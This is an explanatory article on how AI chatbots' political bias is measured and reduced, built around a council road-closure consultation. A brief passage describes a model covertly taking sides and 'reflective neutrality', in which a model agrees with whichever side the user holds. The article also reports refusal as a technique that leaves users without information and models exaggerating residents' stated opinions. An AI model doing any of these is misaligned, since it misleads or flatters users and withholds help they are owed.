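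The study covers single requests, with no earlier conversation. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the team plans to examine what happens when a chatbot knows a user's history. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's answers shifted slightly towards the user's side when it had that history.

### Paired prompts from opposite sides

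In a paired test, a model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.

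| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt used |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic describes the top four as similar. The comparison with GPT-5 is less secure, because the Claude models had a system prompt that told them to be even-handed and GPT-5 had none. (Gemini had none either, and scored highest.)

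A paired test checks whether swapping the sides changes the quality of the help, so it measures neutrality of procedure. It does not require either answer to be balanced, and a model could score 100% by writing two equally one-sided essays, which may be what the users wanted. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its responses (Anthropic first published this figure as 28%, then corrected it). A paired test also does not measure how a model behaves when a request takes no side, such as a request to summarise the consultation.

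Equal quality is also the wrong standard when the evidence favors one side, because it leads to false balance. An essay claiming that the detour takes 20 minutes should be less well supported than one that gives the engineers' figure of four minutes.

Anthropic has kept running the test on newer models. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The improvement came from more even treatment of requests for funny political stories and for arguments to convince the user. With scores this close to 100%, the test can no longer distinguish good models very well. Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed, so it is testing for behaviour that it rewards in training.

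### Scoring answers against a rubric

OpenAI tests single answers against a rubric, which is a written guide to scoring. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 US political and cultural topics. Each topic has five versions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. GPT-5 thinking, an OpenAI model, graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

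- dismissing the user's political view, for example by putting their words in scare quotes;
- amplifying the user's political view;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully when the user did not ask for a one-sided answer;
- refusing a political question without good reason.

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Of the older models, GPT-4o had a worst score of 0.107 and o3 had a worst score of 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, and charged liberal questions caused the most bias.

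OpenAI also wrote reference answers to show what objectivity should look like, and even these did not score zero, so the 30% reduction may understate the progress made toward them. Suppose the reference answers scored 0.05, an older model 0.10 and a newer one 0.07. The newer model's score would be 30% lower, but it would have closed 60% of the gap between the older model and the reference answers.

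The rubric combines neutrality between views and respect for the user, both as OpenAI's own published standards define them. Like the framing rates described earlier, the score measures the amount of bias but not its direction. OpenAI left web search out of the test, so the score doesn't measure bias in how a report's sources are chosen.

OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of political responses could show such signs under the same estimate.

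OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in how their models perform. Anthropic's results put two competitors ahead of Claude, and the company published its questions and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test. OpenAI published sample questions and a simplified version of the grader's instructions. Its results cover only GPT-5 and older models, while the Post's test in June 2026 used GPT-5.5.

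### Ratings by users of different parties

A company's rubric may not match what its users consider biased. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that the public probably perceives more bias than OpenAI's researchers measured.

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford University measured bias by asking the public. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs for political slant, without telling them which models had written them. The study produced 180,126 ratings, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). By this measure, a model is unbiased if people on both sides see it as favouring neither.

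*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. On average, models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. In one example of the answers people were reacting to, an Alibaba model argued that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime.

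The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. Their answers used words such as "complex" and "sides" more often, and people found them less biased and of higher quality. The perceived left-wing slant fell most among Republicans. But this does not show that the neutral answers were more accurate or complete, because participants rated only what they read. Hall acknowledges that the answers that seem neutral may not be the factual ones, and warns that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo.

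For the Washington Post's test, Schaul used questions from this study but limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter, rather than a panel of users, decided whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided model, giving a purely right-leaning answer only once. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%.

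OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space to add context. Gemini, however, usually included both sides even within the thirty-word limit. The limit shows which points a model prioritizes, as a summary does, but it may overstate the slant of the longer answers people usually get.

### When a model is the grader

OpenAI, Anthropic, and Bruinsma and colleagues all used models as graders, because paying people to read 148,000 texts would cost too much. If the grader leans to one side, it will rate neutral texts as biased and texts that share its lean as neutral. A grader may also rate texts from its own company's models more favourably.

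Anthropic checked for this by having GPT-5 grade a sample of the pairs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. But most pairs pass, so the two graders would often agree by chance. If each passed 90% of pairs at random, a rate suggested by the six models' average score, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Correcting for that chance agreement gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, which is moderate.

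The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, disagreed most over Llama 4. According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely noted that the issue was complex, and it also passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed both kinds. Llama's score of 66% therefore depends partly on how the grader interprets "even-handed". Neither grader misread the facts, but Claude's stricter interpretation seems better for someone who wants equal help for each side.

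Two graders can also agree because they share the same fault. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of "far left" content but only 2.0% of "far right" content. Suppose a grader like this labels 100 neutral texts and marks 20 as left-leaning, 5 as right-leaning and the rest as neutral. It will report a 15-point lean to the left that does not exist. The grader in Kennedy and colleagues' study of news summaries instead chose "centre" too often, which would hide a real lean.

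Human checks help only if the people doing them are varied enough. In the Post's test, a second model labelled repeated answers and agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases. That figure measures agreement with one reporter, and a reporter with different politics might have drawn the line between left and right elsewhere. Bruinsma and colleagues had prepared 540 texts for two people to label but had not finished that check when they published. Models cannot yet replace a panel of users either, since Hall says AI cannot predict users' perceptions accurately.

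### Readers who see neutral text as hostile

Raters' own views are known to distort their judgements of bias. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. Each group thought the reports were biased against its own side. The two groups even disagreed about how many of the references to Israel were favourable.

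The effect makes it hard to tell a text's slant from its readers' politics. Let *L* be how far a text leans left, and *h* how far each side's suspicion shifts its rating. Republicans will rate the text at *L* + *h* and Democrats at *L* − *h*. If Republicans give it 0.5 and Democrats 0.1, the average suggests a real lean of 0.3, and half the gap suggests a suspicion effect of 0.2. A neutral text would get 0.2 from Republicans and −0.2 from Democrats, so each side would see it as favouring the other.

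Hostile perception cannot easily explain the findings of Westwood, Hall and Grimmer, because Democrats also saw most of the models as leaning left, towards their own side, though it may explain why Republicans saw a larger slant. But the calculation above assumes that both sides are equally suspicious. If Republicans distrust AI companies more than Democrats do, the average will overstate the lean to the left.

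Suspicion matters less to Stray's test of maximum equal approval, provided that it lowers approval equally on both sides.

### Why one model can pass and fail

Imagine that council staff try all five designs on the same model before using it for the consultation.

| Design | What the staff do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Ask whether towns should restrict cars, yes or no | It says yes, so it seems to lean towards supporters. |
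| Party comparison | Compare its texts with the local parties' positions | It is about equally far from each party. |
| Paired prompts | Request a speech for the closure and one against it | The speeches are equally good, so it passes. |
| Rubric | Ask why the council is "at war with drivers" | It calmly explains both views, so it passes. |
| User ratings | Show residents its 30-word answer on whether to close the road | Both sides see a lean towards supporters. |

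These results are consistent with each other. The model has a preference that appears when it must choose or has little space, but it can still help both sides equally when they ask.

Two real tests of Grok 4.3 show a similar contrast. In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but purely left-leaning answers were still more common than right-leaning ones. In the test by Bruinsma and colleagues in Sweden, it stood to the right of the other models on migration, crime and gender. A model can be more conservative than its competitors and still present left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones.

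Results also depend on the country, because the political middle differs from one country to another. The Swedish study adapted its method from one used in the United States. Bruinsma and colleagues report that all the models tested there leaned more towards the Democrats than the Republicans. In the Post's test, supporting a single public health insurer counted as left-leaning. In Sweden, where parties across the spectrum accept tax-funded healthcare, similar support would reveal much less about which party a model favours.

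Even the language of a question can change a model's answer. When Barmettler put the same referendums to models in Switzerland's four national languages, GPT-5.4's answers were consistent across all the languages 98% of the time, compared with 50% for a model from the French company Mistral.

Some disagreements between tests come from facts rather than politics. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that models built for factual accuracy can appear biased when the facts favour one side of a dispute.

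### What agreement between tests would show

Passing several tests of bias is stronger evidence that a model is unbiased than passing one, provided that the tests don't share the same weakness. Suppose a biased model has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests' errors are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three use the same flawed grader, the chance could be as high as 20%.

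So far, the tests agree mainly on the direction in which models lean on US political questions. Quizzes, users' ratings and the Post's scoring all tend to place them left of centre. The Post took its questions from the Stanford and Dartmouth study, so those two results are not fully independent, but the quizzes use other questions, and the tests used different kinds of judges. The finding is therefore unlikely to come only from one faulty grader or from Republican raters' suspicion.

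Agreement between tests on the direction of a lean does not establish how large the lean is in everyday use, whether it comes from the training data or from later training, or whether it is unfair. It is also of little help to the council in judging summaries, since even a model that scores 98% on paired prompts may leave out the view of the ten people who want a part-time closure.

The council could test for that directly. Staff could have the model summarise 20 past consultations several times each, using ones whose responses they have already counted, and compare the summaries with the counts. To check for a political lean, they could rewrite the responses so that the majority and minority swapped sides, and see whether the model treated the new minority the same way as the old one. That would be enough for the council's purposes, though the results would apply only to that model, those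 instructions and that kind of consultation.

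## Methods for reducing bias and where they stop working

If the council's tests showed that its summaries kept leaving out the smallest group, the council could reword its request, change which responses it gives the model, or generate several drafts and pick the best. The model's developer has more options because it also controls training. The table shows what each kind of change can affect.

| What changes | Bias it can reduce | Bias it leaves |
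|---|---|---|
| Training data | Unfair associations with groups, and a lean towards views that are common on the web | Errors from an unrepresentative set of responses |
| Later training on ratings | Systematic error, unfairness or favouritism that raters can recognise | Any bias the raters share |
| Instructions | Loaded wording and a poor division of space between views | Points the model overlooks |
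| Retrieval | Systematic error in which views reach the model | The absence of views nobody wrote down |
| Choosing among drafts | Errors that vary from draft to draft | Errors that every draft contains |
| Disclosure to the reader | Wrong conclusions that readers would otherwise draw | Any slant in the text |

The council can easily remove a systematic error by giving the model all 100 responses instead of 20, but it still has to choose between proportional and equal representation before it can write suitable instructions.

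### Five measures of a fair news summary

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi tested both instructions and choosing among drafts on a task much like the council's. They collected 742 news articles about 181 events, with each event covered by outlets on the left, in the centre and on the right. These labels describe outlets, so an individual article may not fit its label. Thirteen open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), summarised the articles about each event.

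The researchers scored every summary on five measures:

- *Neutralisation* is the share of sentences with a neutral tone.
- *Equal fairness* is a gap. Software labels each sentence left, centre or right, and the gap is the largest share minus the smallest.
- *Ratio fairness* is the distance between the mix of political positions in the articles and the mix in the summary.
- *Entity coverage* is the share of the people, organisations and other named things in the articles that the summary also names.
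- *Entity sentiment similarity* is the distance between the tone of the articles and the tone of the summary towards the two things they name most often.

Higher scores are better for neutralisation and entity coverage, and lower scores are better for the other three. The two distances are Wasserstein distances, which measure how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. If *p* stands for the shares in the articles and *q* for those in the summary, the distance for political positions is

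distance = |*p*_left − *q*_left| + |(*p*_left + *p*_centre) − (*q*_left + *q*_centre)|

In one of the paper's examples, the articles are split equally between the three positions, but the summary is 15% left, 20% centre and 65% right. The distance is |0.333 − 0.15| + |0.667 − 0.35|, or 0.50.

Some of these measures conflict. Suppose two articles about an event come from the left, one from the centre and one from the right. A summary with the same mix has a distance of 0 from the articles but a gap of 25 percentage points between positions. Giving each position a third of the summary removes the gap but raises the distance to 0.25. A neutral tone can also conflict with preserving sentiment, because if every article criticises a senator, a summary written in neutral sentences misreports the articles.

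The table compares a mid-sized model from each family with the family's largest.

| Model | Neutral sentences | Equal fairness (gap) | Ratio fairness (distance) | Entities kept | Entity sentiment (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.9% | 0.481 | 0.540 | 10.3% | 0.287 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.2% | 0.578 | 0.517 | 9.1% | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.1% | 0.590 | 0.413 | 8.2% | 0.287 |
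| Llama 3 70B | 41.7% | 0.613 | 0.420 | 6.7% | 0.309 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.1% | 0.553 | 0.470 | 9.3% | 0.282 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 53.3% | 0.496 | 0.589 | 8.0% | 0.297 |

Of the 13 models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 72B had the two smallest gaps but the two largest distances from the articles' mix. The conflict therefore appeared in practice, although part of it may come from the scoring, because one measure uses labels for single sentences and the other uses labels for whole summaries.

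Huang and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models were the fairest. The evidence is strongest for Llama, where the 8B model beat the 70B model on all five measures. Qwen2.5 7B beat the 72B model on three measures but lost on two, including neutrality of tone, so a user who cared most about tone would choose the larger model.

### Debiasing prompts and a judge model

The researchers then tried four prompts. The first told the model to separate facts from opinions and represent different perspectives in a balanced way. The second told it only that it was an unbiased summarisation assistant. The third was a structured prompt that listed steps, such as identifying each side's view and pointing out one-sided articles. The fourth gave each publisher's name and political leaning and asked for a proportional summary that preserved the original sentiment.

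The structured prompt gave the most consistent improvement, while the effects of the others depended heavily on the model. With debiasing instructions, all three model families produced summaries that named slightly fewer of the people and organisations in the articles. A council could therefore get a better-balanced summary that no longer mentions the doctor's surgery.

The prompt that included the publishers' leanings produced the most neutral tone but also the largest drop in the summaries' word overlap with the articles. The size of that drop is doubtful, because the published scores fall by 0.037 or 0.038 for almost every Llama and Qwen model, from the smallest to the largest, which is oddly uniform for separate measurements.

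In the judge method, the largest model in each family compared the family's summaries in pairs, and the summary with the most wins became the final one. This narrowed the gap between political positions for Llama and changed little for Qwen. For Gemma, it improved ratio fairness but worsened most other scores. The researchers suspect that Gemma's judge, by far the smallest of the three, was less able to follow the instructions. The instructions were also hard to satisfy because they asked for both equal representation and emphasis that matched the sources.

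Tone towards named people and organisations hardly changed under any of these methods. A model can easily add a sentence for an under-represented side, but preserving tone requires keeping track of how the articles treat each person. The researchers suggest, without testing this, that models represent such sentiment too deeply for a prompt to change. Length may be another cause. In one example, 7% of the source sentences about the lawyer Rudy Giuliani were negative, but a summary with only two sentences about him can only have a negative share of 0%, 50% or 100%.

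Instructions have also had mixed results in other studies. People in the Stanford and Dartmouth study saw less slant in answers when researchers told the models to be neutral, but none of the 18 methods that Alessa and colleagues tried worked for every model and problem. A prompt that helped in a published study may therefore have no effect on the council's model, or may make its summaries worse.

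### Do summaries lose the centre or drift towards it?

When Huang and colleagues gave the models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, centrist content made up only 4% to 22% of the summaries' political mix, instead of a third. By contrast, Kennedy and colleagues found that summaries drifted towards the centre.

Both results can hold because the studies measured "centre" differently. If a news summary has two mildly worded sentences of left-wing argument and two of right-wing argument, software that labels each sentence will report 50% left, 50% right and 0% centre. A grader that reads the whole text, as Kennedy's did, will probably call it centrist because the two sides balance. A summary can lack the content typical of centrist outlets and still take a middle position overall.

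The graders may also err in opposite directions. Kennedy's grader chose "centre" too often when tested on articles with known labels, while the software in the other study may choose it too rarely. Its developers trained it on news articles, and Huang and colleagues say human checks would help show how its errors affect the scores. An easy check would be to run it on the centrist articles and count how many it labels correctly. The studies also used different models, and one summarised single articles while the other combined several.

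Models may make a person's opinion more extreme when they pass it on. *Stance Drift* (2026) tested nine models on 112 propositions, and all nine made opinions more extreme more often than they moderated them. GPT-5.4 preserved the original stance in 59% of cases, made it more extreme in 33% and moderated it in only 0.2%. A summary might thus present a resident who wrote that the closure was "probably worth trying" as a firm supporter. Training a model to write less centrist text might improve its news summaries but make this problem worse.

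### Training on the best drafts

Generating several drafts helps only if at least one of them is good. Suppose 20% of a model's drafts include the part-time option. The chance that at least one of nine drafts includes it is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. If the model never includes the option, generating more drafts won't help.

Ri, Deas and McKeown (*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, 2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to summarise what one political side said in a set of opinion articles. In one version, a second model scored nine drafts and picked the best. In another, the researchers used such scores to train Llama to prefer its better drafts. People then counted the main points in the articles and in the summaries.

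| Method | Points included | Points omitted | Unsupported points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Model revises its own draft | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Best of nine drafts | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Training on the scored drafts | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Training gave the best result on every measure, while asking the model to criticise and revise its own work achieved little. Even after training, the average summary left out more than half the points.

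Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, trained models to represent groups of documents more evenly. Their method, FairPO, starts with a summary of a set of product reviews or tweets and identifies the most over-represented and most under-represented groups. The model then writes two more summaries, each after a tenth of the documents has been removed, all from one of those two groups. Of the three summaries, the one with the most even coverage becomes the preferred example in training and the least even becomes the rejected one. FairPO also gives more weight to examples that offset the model's usual errors.

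Coverage is even when the documents in each group are, on average, equally likely to be reflected in the summary. A group with more documents should therefore have more influence, which is closer to proportional than to equal representation. The researchers measured unevenness within individual summaries and also after averaging over all the summaries, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel out.

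| Model | Single summaries, before | Single summaries, after | All summaries, before | All summaries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 | 4.53 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 | 4.04 | 1.57 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 | 4.15 | 1.35 | 0.46 |

Training reduced statistical bias, which corresponds to the average over all summaries, by 62% to 73%. It reduced unevenness within single summaries by only 12% to 21%, so a council that reads only one summary would see mostly the smaller improvement.

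Stating in the prompt how the documents were distributed also reduced bias, but unlike FairPO, it made the summaries worse. A grading model preferred Gemma's original summaries to the prompted ones by margins of 43 to 51 percentage points for fluency, relevance and factual accuracy.

### Training for political consistency

Training can also target neutrality. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) uses 50 pairs of political subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asks a model to argue that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong. *Sentiment consistency* measures whether the model uses similar rhetoric for both subjects in a pair, and *helpfulness consistency* measures how directly it does what the user asked. A model can score well on the first by hedging everything and on the second by writing whatever propaganda the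 user requests, so the training targets both.

For each training topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference answer. It then placed the trained model's answers on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with the highest reward at 3. On these prompts the total reward was

reward = balance × helpfulness

Because the two scores are multiplied, a useless answer gets no reward, however balanced it is. For other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts and used a different model, GPT-5.5, to grade the results.

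| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with a neutrality prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

Anthropic's system prompt for even-handedness made Claude's rhetoric more consistent but its answers less helpful, so the average of its consistency and helpfulness scores barely changed. Training raised both scores for Qwen, and a small trained model outscored every larger commercial model in the test. Training also raised Qwen's score on Anthropic's paired prompts, which were not used in the training, from 82% to 98%.

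The helpfulness measure captures consistency less than its name suggests, because it averages the scores of single answers without comparing the two sides. A model that gave both sides equally half-hearted help would score about 50%. Part of the rise to 95% therefore reflects a greater willingness to write one-sided arguments on request. Phan and colleagues did not test summaries, and they acknowledge that if the reference answers are lopsided, the trained model will learn a lopsided idea of balance.

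### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Developers also have to decide what a neutral system should do. Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible and propose eight techniques for approximating it. The first four in the table apply to single answers, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the AI systems in use.

| Technique | Example for the road closure | Advantage | Drawback |
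|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to discuss the closure. | It takes no side in that answer, and users understand it. | Users learn nothing. |
| Avoidance | It explains how road closures work instead. | Users get some information. | The answer may frustrate them or hint at an opinion. |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view. | Users can compare the arguments. | Someone has to decide what is reasonable, and answers get long. |
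| Output transparency | It argues for the closure and says that the answer favours it. | Users can allow for the lean. | The argument may sway them anyway. |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives drivers and cyclists the same answer. | Everyone gets equal treatment. | The answer ignores personal needs and may still lean. |
| Reflective neutrality | It agrees with whichever side the user supports. | Users get the perspective they prefer. | It can reinforce their existing bias. |
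| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings. | Users can choose a suitable model. | The leanings remain. |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different models favour different sides. | Users can compare them. | Answers may conflict, and some models may spread false information. |

Fisher and colleagues rate the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on control. It conflicts with reflective neutrality, because a system cannot give everyone the same answer and also agree with each of them.

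Reasonable pluralism and uniform neutrality suit the consultation best, because councillors need all three views and should all receive the same summary. With reflective neutrality, supporters and opponents on the council would each read a version that agreed with them, and would then have to debate the closure from different accounts of what residents said.

Both kinds of transparency depend on what readers do with the information. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. Stanford HAI lists a policy brief which found that labelling messages as AI-written may not make them less persuasive. A specific disclosure is probably more useful than a general warning. Councillors can learn which way to correct their impression from "These 100 people chose to respond, and a survey found 40% support", but not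 from "AI can make mistakes".

Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" for whole systems, which would show a model's leanings on several issues and the sources of its training data. They concede that choosing what goes on the label is a political decision. A government could, for example, require a score for how much a model supports the current leader.

### How ten models answered

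Fisher and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2024 or early 2025 and now superseded, to see which of the four answer-level techniques they used. They decided in advance on the right behaviour for each type of question. The table shows how often four of the models behaved that way, and the last column shows how often people agreed with GPT-4o's grades of the answers.

| Questions and desired behaviour | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek R1 | Human agreement |
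|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to vote: answer directly | 89% | 93% | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Political opinions: present several views | 99% | 98% | 92% | 69% | 84% |
| Universal human rights: answer directly | 65% | 8% | 65% | 21% | 50% |
| Harmful requests: refuse | 100% | 93% | 70% | 17% | 90% |

On political opinions, most of the models already presented several views nearly every time. The main exception was R1, which took a side without saying so in 21% of its answers. Claude also often presented several views on human rights, where the researchers wanted a plain answer, so a habit of always giving both sides can turn into false balance. But people agreed with the grader on only half of the human rights answers they checked, so the human rights results are unreliable.

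GPT-4o did best overall in a test that it also graded. Stanford HAI reports that open models showed more political bias overall than closed ones. On political opinions, however, the open models OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 took sides in 2.0% and 3.4% of answers, compared with 6.0% for the closed GPT-4o mini.

### Limits that better engineering may remove

Uneven training data is a serious problem, but developers can reduce it by collecting more text in small languages and about local affairs. The results for Qwen3-14B also suggest that training on about 1,000 well-chosen prompts can change habits that a model learned from a vast amount of text. But such training cannot supply facts that the data never contained, which have to come from better sources or a better search.

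Weak graders limit both testing and training, and a model trained on a grader's scores will learn the grader's mistakes. Ri and colleagues checked graders on 370 summaries with known correct scores. One LLM's faithfulness ratings correlated with the correct scores at 0.71, the highest of any method. But it picked the more faithful of two summaries of the same articles only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. A smaller program built to check factual consistency was right 77% of the time. A judge model has to pick the better of two drafts, so developers should test graders on that task before relying on them.

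Models are also too sensitive to wording. A council officer who asks for a summary of an "anti-car scheme" may get a different one from an officer who writes "safer streets scheme". *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models with prompts that used one side's preferred terms or the other's, and all ten shifted towards the side whose terms appeared. In the seven open models, changing the terms reversed the position in 24% of paired multiple-choice answers and about 10% of paired written ones. Written answers shifted by 0.25 to 0.36 points in the three closed models and by 0.27 to 0.92 in the open ones. The spread suggests that developers can reduce the effect, though no model in the study was free of it.

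### Limits that will remain

Better models cannot remove the limit on space. If each sentence covers one view, a view's share of a summary of *k* sentences can be wrong by up to 1/(2*k*) even with the best possible rounding, or 10 percentage points for five sentences. To guarantee an error of no more than one point, the summary would need 50 sentences, which most councillors would find too long. A skilled writer can fit two views into one sentence, but every short text still has to leave something out.

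Conflicts between standards are harder to classify because some come from weak methods. The system prompt for Claude seemed to force a choice between consistent rhetoric and helpful answers, but training later improved both in another model. By contrast, the conflicts between equal and proportional representation, and between the fairness criteria for risk scores, follow from arithmetic outside a few special cases, so no training method can remove them. It is therefore worth trying to remove a trade-off found in a test unless someone has proved that it is unavoidable.

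Someone also has to choose a target for every method in this section. FairPO rewards even coverage of documents, while Phan and colleagues reward the midpoint between two reference answers. They point out that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus, and suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who deliberate before making recommendations. That would give more people a say in the target, but a developer would still have to decide whether to follow the assembly, which country to draw it from and what to ask it.
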